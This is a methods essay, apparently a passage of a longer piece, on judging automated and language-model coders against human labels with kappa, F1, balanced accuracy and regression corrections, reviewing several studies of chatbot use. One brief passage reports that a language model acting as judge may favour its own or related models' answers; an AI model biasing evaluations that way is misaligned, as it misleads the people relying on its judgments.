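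Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected figure, but apply the correction when the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. They estimate the error rates from messages sampled the same way as the main data, because errors may be more common in content that many people see. Moore and colleagues' samples are enriched, so a researcher would need to weight the counts back to the full logs before using them for this correction.

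Errors in the human labels can also bias this correction. Suppose the reference labels for program B come from the fallible person in the earlier examples, who has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 and flags 125 of the 1,000 messages. If the program's errors are independent of the person's, its measured sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.61 and its measured specificity from 0.90 to 0.88. With these values, the formula gives 125, the number of messages the person would flag, instead of the true 100.

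*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a second correction can remove the person's errors if the person's error rates are known. Here, (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) gives 0.10 again. The error rates have to come from better labels, such as an adjudicated sample.

The result is worse if researchers use the measured rates on a collection with a different base rate. If only 1% of messages are lonely, program B flags 108 per 1,000. Correcting this with the program's true error rates gives 10, but using the rates measured against the fallible person gives about −21. Researchers can at least see that a negative count is wrong, whereas 125 looks reasonable.

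### Balanced accuracy for comparing models

Companies often use one language model to judge others, for example to see which of two chatbots breaks safety rules more often. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which Powers recommends under the name informedness.

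Their main argument follows from the equation for the flagged share. If the true rates for two chatbots differ by 10 percentage points, a judge with the same error rates for both will measure a difference of J times 10 points. Program B has a J of 0.80, so it would measure 8 points, whereas program A would measure 5.9. Program B overcounts, but it preserves more of the difference, even though the two programs have nearly the same F1 and kappa.

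In one of Collot and colleagues' real examples, 8.3% of responses broke the rules. One judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and the other had 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge scored higher on accuracy, F1 and kappa (0.42 against 0.38), but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 choices between three judges, each used to rank five chatbots. Choosing by balanced accuracy gave the best ranking 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation didn't include kappa, and it drew each judge's error rates completely at random, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, which real judges seldom are.

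J leaves out random variation, which affects whether a judge can detect a difference. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, a strict judge finds 20% of violations and raises no false alarms, while a looser one finds 25% and wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable responses. They prefer the looser judge because its J is higher, at 0.225 against 0.20. Suppose each judge assesses 1,000 responses from each of two chatbots, one that breaks the rules 15% of the time and another that breaks them 25% of the time.

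| | Strict judge | Looser judge |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates | 3.0% and 5.0% | 5.9% and 8.1% |
| Measured difference | 2.0 points | 2.25 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.88 points | 1.14 points |
| Difference in standard errors | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The strict judge measures a smaller difference but detects it more reliably because it raises fewer false alarms, which add noise. The Matthews correlation from the last section reflects this noise and correctly ranks the strict judge higher, at 0.41 against 0.35. J matters most when there is so much data that random variation has little effect.

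Neither measure helps if the judge treats the chatbots differently. Collot and colleagues warn that a model acting as judge may favour its own answers or those of related models, which would distort the comparison even if the judge's balanced accuracy were high.

### When codes go into a regression

Researchers often want to know whether a code is related to something else, such as the time of day or a user's age. Coding errors can hide a real relationship or create a false one. Suppose 20% of messages sent at night are lonely, and 10% of those sent during the day. Program B would flag 26% of the night messages and 18% of the day messages, so the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8. The odds ratio, which a logistic regression estimates, falls from 2.25 to 1.60.

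Misclassification is a more serious problem if the error rates differ between groups. Suppose 10% of messages express loneliness both day and night, but at night people joke more often about being alone, so program B's specificity is 0.85 at night and 0.90 during the day. It would flag 22.5% of night messages and 18% of day messages. With 10,000 messages from each period, this false difference would be almost eight standard errors from zero, and more data would only make it look more certain. The program's overall kappa of 0.53 doesn't show that its specificity differs between night and day.

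In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 language models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels led to a different result from the human labels, either on whether a difference was statistically significant or on its direction.

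The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, when the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference are averaged. Random labels would give 53%. GPT-4o, the best of the models, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed. These models are now old, and some of the wrong conclusions involved results close to the significance threshold, which a few labels can change, but errors also occurred further from the threshold.

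A high F1 reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. In one task, some combinations of model and instructions had an F1 of 0.93 and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues found no link between this risk and agreement among the human annotators. That evidence is limited because they had removed the items on which annotators disagreed, which left most tasks with perfect agreement.

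Researchers can also easily cheat by choosing the model and instructions that give the result they want. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a significant difference. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers fix these choices in advance and report every combination they try.

### Correcting a regression with human labels

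Researchers can correct these errors if people code a random sample of the same messages. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the program's result for the whole collection and subtracts the error found in the sample. Suppose program B flags 18.0% of 100,000 messages. In a random sample of 1,000, people flag 10.5% and the program flags 18.7%, so the program's figure is 8.2 points too high. The corrected estimate is 18.0 − 8.2, or 9.8%.

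With a program as error-prone as this one, the estimate is actually slightly less precise than the human sample alone. A later version of the method therefore gives the program less weight:

estimate = human rate in sample + weight × (program's rate in collection − program's rate in sample)

The best weight here is about 0.49, which gives 10.5 + 0.49 × (18.0 − 18.7), or 10.2%. This estimate is about as precise as one from having people code 1,640 messages instead of 1,000. With program A, the equivalent would be about 1,530 messages. Because the correction removes program B's overcount, the program's usefulness here depends on how closely its labels follow the human ones, as measured by the Matthews correlation.

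Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues also introduced in 2023, works on individual messages. A statistical model first predicts the human code for every message from the program's code and other information. If a person coded the message, the method subtracts the prediction from the human code, divides the difference by the message's chance of being selected for human coding, and adds the result to the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 for a message that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection. If a person flags it, its new value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.1, or 7.3, and if they don't, it is −2.7. If people flag 30% of such messages, the new values average 0.3. If the true share is different, the corrections move the average over all such messages, coded or not, to that share on average. The researcher then uses the new values in the regression.

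*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference both work without assumptions about the program's errors, as long as researchers know each message's chance of selection for human labeling and the human labels are correct. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning often removed more bias, but its performance varied more between datasets.

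Neither method can make up for having very few human labels. When Baumann and colleagues replaced some of the program's labels with human ones, they found false differences 30% to 38% of the time. Corrections brought that rate close to the intended 5%, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no program, they found false differences about 10% of the time. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a program. A well-weighted correction should at least match the human sample when that sample is large, but with a small sample the correction is uncertain.

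Human errors also bias estimates after these corrections. Chew and Williams used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where crowdworkers had marked personal attacks. Treating labels from a separate group of crowdworkers as the truth, they estimated a coefficient of −1.42 for the relationship between being logged in and making an attack. Design-based supervised learning with the majority label of two human ratings gave about −1.09, and none of its 95% intervals in 200 repetitions contained the true value. Using the majority label didn't remove the bias in their simulations either, because difficult items misled both coders.

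They fixed this by sending about a quarter of the human-coded comments to adjudication and adding a second correction based on the results. The average error fell from 0.33 to 0.01, and 97.5% of the intervals contained the true value. Estimates were more accurate with both the adjudicated and unadjudicated human labels than with the adjudicated ones alone. The adjudicators saw more of the comments on which the two ratings differed, but also some on which the ratings agreed, which avoids the problem with rechecking only disagreements.

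## What have studies of conversations reported, and do their choices hold up?

Jean Carletta brought kappa into dialogue research in 1996. People who labelled dialogues were reporting agreement in several incompatible ways, and she argued that they should adopt kappa from content analysis. She also repeated that field's rule of thumb that a value above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. Her formula estimates chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels, as Scott's pi does, so the "kappa" in later dialogue papers is often not Cohen's.

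Since then, researchers have often chosen between kappa and F1 according to the habits of their field. In motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, trained raters code sessions line by line. In 2016, Michael Tanana and colleagues tested programs that did this coding and reported kappa in a journal on addiction treatment. Their better program scored above 0.60 for therapists' questions but poorly for clients' talk about changing. In 2019, Jie Cao and several of the same researchers reported F1 for similar codes at a computational linguistics conference.

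### What people use ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a representative sample of conversations, that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Co-author David Deming explains in his newsletter, forklightning, that GPT-5 coded messages one at a time, with the ten previous messages as context. The codes covered whether the message was work-related, what it was about and how satisfied the user seemed.

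Another code sorted messages into asking, doing and expressing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which used these codes on Australian conversations, defines asking as seeking information or advice, doing as requesting that ChatGPT perform a task (such as drafting a report), and expressing as neither.

*How People Use ChatGPT* checked its codes on 149 conversations from the public WildChat collection, according to Thoughtful Technologist's blog review of the same name. Kappa between human raters was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for interaction quality. If the raters' errors were independent, even a perfect program would reach a kappa of only about 0.68 with one rater on topic and 0.36 on interaction quality.

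Kappa is a reasonable choice for measuring agreement between human raters on these codes, since topics have no natural positive label. But the main findings are percentages, and kappa doesn't show whether a percentage is too high. For example, Chatterji and colleagues found that programming and self-expression each make up a small share of use. A category that covers 2% of conversations would appear about three times in a sample of 149, which is too few to measure recall. Even a low rate of false alarms could inflate its reported share.

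The growth in non-work messages is harder to explain as a coding error. Thoughtful Technologist suggests that biased coding might have caused it, and gives an invented example of a work conversation that the prompt coded as non-work because it ended with a casual message. Such mistakes could inflate the non-work share. But constant error rates would shrink the measured growth, so coding could have created the trend only if the rates changed, for instance if people began to end more work conversations with "thanks". Comparing the automated codes with human codes for messages from the beginning and end of the period would show whether the error rates changed.

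A second study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), shares its main title with Chatterji and colleagues' paper. It applied similar codes to whole conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The team labelled about 50 conversations from each country by hand, dropped the ambiguous ones and compared their labels for the remaining 194 with the program's. They reported accuracy, kappa and macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for each label), and described the overall agreement as substantial.

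F1 was 0.84 for asking and 0.77 for doing. For expressing, recall was 0.78 but precision was only 0.35, so the program used that label about 2.2 times as often as people did. The team explains that many of these conversations contained both a request and some personal disclosure. A reader who saw only the overall kappa might miss this difference and trust the program's estimate of how often people confide in ChatGPT. Reporting several measures was the right choice, and the separate precision and recall figures were the most useful.

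The number of people in a comparison also matters. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), two researchers and a program sorted conversations by area of life, using categories from research on how people spend their time. Fleiss' kappa for all three raters was 0.605, and the program's kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.743. The study concludes that the disagreements reflect real ambiguity rather than systematic error.

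Neither number is enough to show that the program can code as well as a person. The 0.605 includes the program, so it isn't a human benchmark, and a consensus label is easier to match than one person's. The study also found that the program agreed with one of the researchers more often than the two researchers agreed with each other. That is better evidence, but the same result could occur if the program shared that researcher's habits.

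### Replies to people with delusions

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) state a reason for choosing kappa over F1. They rewrote published case descriptions of people with psychosis as 16 messages to a chatbot and collected replies from four language models. Two people then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their kappa over the 448 answers was 0.80. The two raters discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer to each question.

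Three other language models answered the same questions. Their kappas with the settled answers were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

Reese and colleagues preferred kappa because they considered it robust to class imbalance and expected the models to answer "no" too often. This reason is weak because kappa also depends on how common each label is, and F1 for "yes" gives a model no credit for agreeing on "no". Kappa can even be higher for a judge that answers "no" too often. It was higher for the earlier cautious program, which missed more than half of the lonely messages, than for the eager one with the same F1. In a safety test, recall would reveal the problem immediately.

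A better argument for kappa in this study is that "yes" could easily be the usual answer to some of the questions, such as whether the reply gives any practical advice. A model that always answered "yes" to such a question would get a high F1 but a kappa of 0.

Gemini, with a kappa of 0.75, seems somewhat worse than another person would be. The 0.80 between the two people measures agreement between individuals, whereas Gemini's score measures agreement with the answers the two settled on after discussion. If a third person were as good as the first two, and everyone's errors were independent, that person would have a kappa of 0.80 to 0.89 with the settled answers, depending on how many mistakes the discussion removed. The two people had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so matching them wouldn't show that a model can judge replies as well as a psychiatrist.

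Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the overall kappas don't show. Gemini agreed perfectly with people about whether a reply had failed to recommend professional help, but the majority vote had a kappa of 0.34 on whether a reply had encouraged or embellished a delusion. With 64 independent replies, the 95% interval for that kappa would be roughly 0.1 to 0.6, even if people had answered "yes" for half of them. The real uncertainty is greater because each message produced four of the replies. Reese and colleagues ran each model 25 times, which measures how much its answers vary between runs but not how much the scores would change with different messages.

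All 16 messages came from descriptions of psychosis. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they included no other kinds of message for comparison, so the scores don't show how often the models would raise false alarms about replies to ordinary users.

### Collaborative and directive messages

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) measured how people's expectations affect the way they work with a chatbot. They told 162 people they would be using a particular language model, but gave many of them a stronger or weaker one. Each person worked with the model to recreate an image, write a job application and invent funny acronyms. Claude Haiku 4.5 coded their messages as directive (such as "Try again") or collaborative (such as one that builds on the model's last idea).

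Three people coded 100 of the 3,171 messages, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.506 among them. The program's kappa was 0.269 with their majority label and between 0.25 and 0.30 with each person. Morabito and colleagues describe the program's agreement as fair, and the human agreement they treat as its upper limit as only moderate.

Kappa shows the program's weakness clearly here, and human disagreement explains only part of it. If people's errors were independent, a perfect program could reach a kappa of about 0.71 with each person. The program had given each of its two labels to half of the sampled messages, so expected agreement was 0.5 and the program matched the majority on only about 63 of the 100. People called a message collaborative 27 percentage points more often when the program did than when it didn't. The 95% interval for the program's kappa is about 0.08 to 0.46.

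Morabito and colleagues balanced the sample so that easy agreement on one common label or task wouldn't inflate the result. This makes percentage agreement easier to interpret and ensures that people check enough messages of both kinds. But without weighting, the kappa describes only the balanced sample, not all 3,171 messages.

The study's main finding about these codes is that, in the acronym task, people sent more collaborative messages when they expected a weaker model than the one they got. The program's kappa for that task was only 0.217, calculated from 34 messages. Morabito and colleagues argue that the program's errors could only have hidden a difference between the groups, because it had no information about what each person had been told.

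That argument isn't enough, because a program can make different errors in different groups even if its input doesn't identify the groups. People who expected a weaker model wrote longer messages on this task. The program's instructions used very short messages, such as "No", as examples of directive ones, and full sentences as examples of collaborative ones. If it tended to misclassify long commands as collaborative, it would do so more often in the group that wrote longer messages. The program's input also included part of the chatbot's previous reply, and the groups were talking to different mixtures of strong and weak models. Running the program three times and taking a majority vote, as Morabito and colleagues did, reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias.

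The reported difference may still be real. To test it, people could code a random sample of messages from each group without knowing which group they came from. The researchers could then compare the program's error rates between groups, or use the human codes to correct the estimated difference.

The study also used GPT-5 to score the quality of what people produced. For the images, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.575 with the average of three people's scores, while the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.387. This result is a counterexample to Morabito and colleagues' own claim that a program can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

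Across the three tasks, the average correlation was 0.298 between people and 0.301 for GPT-5, which Morabito and colleagues call similar. But GPT-5 was again compared with the raters' average, which gave it an advantage. If the raters were interchangeable, another person's scores would have correlated with that average at about 0.50 for images, 0.39 for applications and 0.33 for acronyms. GPT-5 did better than that on images but much worse on applications (0.171) and acronyms (0.156).

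### A human benchmark that uses F1

F1 can compare a program with people just as kappa can, though some researchers choose kappa for this purpose. Kim, Jin and Jeon (2025) used F1 in *Constructing Reliable Social Networks from Conversational Data* to compare networks built from classroom talk. Twenty children aged about eight or nine had discussed maths problems during six lessons. Five language models coded each of 4,235 utterances as explaining an idea, engaging with someone else's idea or neither, and the majority label became the program's answer.

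The researchers then turned the codes into networks. When a child explained an idea, the network gained a link from that child to everyone else in the small group. Eight people coded five episodes in the same way. F1 averaged 0.877 between the links from two people's codes and 0.913 between the links from a person's codes and those from the program's.

This is a proper human benchmark because both averages use the same episodes and the same measure, and compare single raters with single raters. Kappa would probably rank the two averages in the same order, provided the program drew about as many links as people did.

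The 0.913 doesn't show that the program coded individual utterances well. If a child explained ten ideas to the same group and the program recognised only one, the links would still be there. Random coding could also match many of the links, because the researchers already knew which children were in each group. Kim and colleagues compared the strengths of the links separately.

The researchers tested the same method on 6,994 utterances from TalkMoves, a collection of maths lessons with existing human labels, this time using kappa as well as F1. The combined program had an accuracy of 0.775, a macro-F1 of 0.700 and a kappa of 0.666. The choice of measure hardly mattered on this collection, because macro-F1 and kappa ranked the five separate models almost identically and the Matthews correlation was within 0.004 of kappa every time.

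Kim and colleagues also measured agreement between the models, which they are careful not to call accuracy. Fleiss' kappa was 0.716 on the original lessons. On TalkMoves, the majority label was correct for 88% of the utterances on which all five models agreed and for 54% of the others. Disagreement between models was therefore a useful guide to which utterances people should check, but about one in eight unanimous labels was still wrong.

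*How Do I ...?* (2026), a study of students' questions to chatbots, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.532 among language models and 0.472 among people labeling the same questions. But the labels the models agreed on differed from the ones people chose. Agreement between models can't replace a comparison with people, since models may misread a codebook in the same way.

That study also reported Gwet's AC1 to check whether uneven label use had made kappa misleadingly low. AC1 was 0.604 for the models and 0.560 for the people, so the models scored higher on both measures, and the AC1 values were close to the kappa values. This is a sensible quick check, although showing how often raters used each label would be more direct.

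### When researchers treat one set of labels as correct

F1 is a natural choice for a tool that sorts statements into well-defined types. Zaitsev (2026), in *An Annotation Scheme and Classifier for Personal Facts in Dialogue*, labelled 2,779 statements such as "I have two cats and a dog", so that a chatbot could decide what to remember about a user. A program trained on some of these labels had a macro-F1 of 81.6%, compared with 72.9% for the best of the language models given only a few examples. Macro-F1 suits this purpose because it gives rare types of fact the same weight as common ones.

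But some of the trained program's advantage could come from learning the annotators' habits. Zaitsev also took at most three statements from each of 1,000 groups of similar statements, which gave rare types a larger share of the sample. This is a good way to test a program on many kinds of fact, but the program's precision could be different in ordinary conversations. That difference would matter because Zaitsev later used the program to describe 55,795 statements.

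In medicine, researchers often report sensitivity and specificity. Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, built a voice chatbot that interviewed people with suspected dementia and the relatives or friends who came with them. They compared the symptoms that came up in these interviews with those from interviews by specialists who did not know the chatbot's results.

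These measures suit the comparison because a missed symptom and an extra one have different consequences. But a specialist's interview doesn't produce a complete list of symptoms. If someone tells the chatbot about getting lost while driving but doesn't mention it to the specialist, it counts as a false positive, even though the symptom may be real. Low specificity could mean that the chatbot misunderstood people or that it asked more thorough questions. Kappa would avoid treating the specialist as correct, but it wouldn't show which interview was more complete. Someone would have to read the extra symptoms and follow them up.

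### What reports leave out

Reports often omit the four counts for each code: how many items both raters flagged, how many only the first flagged, how many only the second flagged, and how many neither flagged. Moore and colleagues published these counts for their chatbot messages, so readers can calculate whichever measure they need. Very different results can have the same kappa, which is 0.60 in each of these invented samples of 1,000 messages.

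| People flag | Program flags | Both flag | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 47 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 100 | 64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 170 | 88 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first program would be useful for collecting clear examples and the third for finding messages for people to check. Reporting accuracy as well wouldn't fully solve the problem, because accuracy doesn't separate misses from false alarms either. A reader can rebuild the whole table if a report gives the sample size, base rate, precision and recall.

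Without the base rate, even precision and recall can be hard to judge. In the four-country study, expressing had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35. Those figures could come from 20 flags that included 7 of 9 true cases, or from 40 flags that included 14 of 18. The 95% interval for recall would be about 0.45 to 0.94 with 9 true cases and 0.55 to 0.91 with 18.

Researchers also need to explain how they chose the sample and which items they removed. Morabito and colleagues describe their balanced sample clearly, so readers can calculate that the program matched people on about 63% of it. Removing ambiguous conversations, as the four-country study did, makes agreement look better than it would be in the full collection, where the program has to label those conversations too. The effect is small if researchers remove only a few, so they should report how many they removed.

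An average over several codes can hide one that failed. The F1 scores for asking, doing and expressing average about 0.70, although the score for expressing is only 0.48. Kim and colleagues' macro-F1 on TalkMoves is also 0.70, but their main table doesn't give separate scores for the five kinds of talk. Separate scores would be especially useful because they chose episodes for their early tests partly to cover the rarer kinds.

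Studies also often omit confidence intervals, which makes small differences look meaningful. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) compared a program's labels with human ones on 100 messages for each of three categories. Kappa was 0.83 for how students interacted with ChatGPT and 0.75 for how ChatGPT responded. If chance agreement was 0.5, the 95% intervals are about 0.72 to 0.94 and 0.62 to 0.88, so the program may have been equally good at both. If several messages came from the same student, the intervals should be wider.
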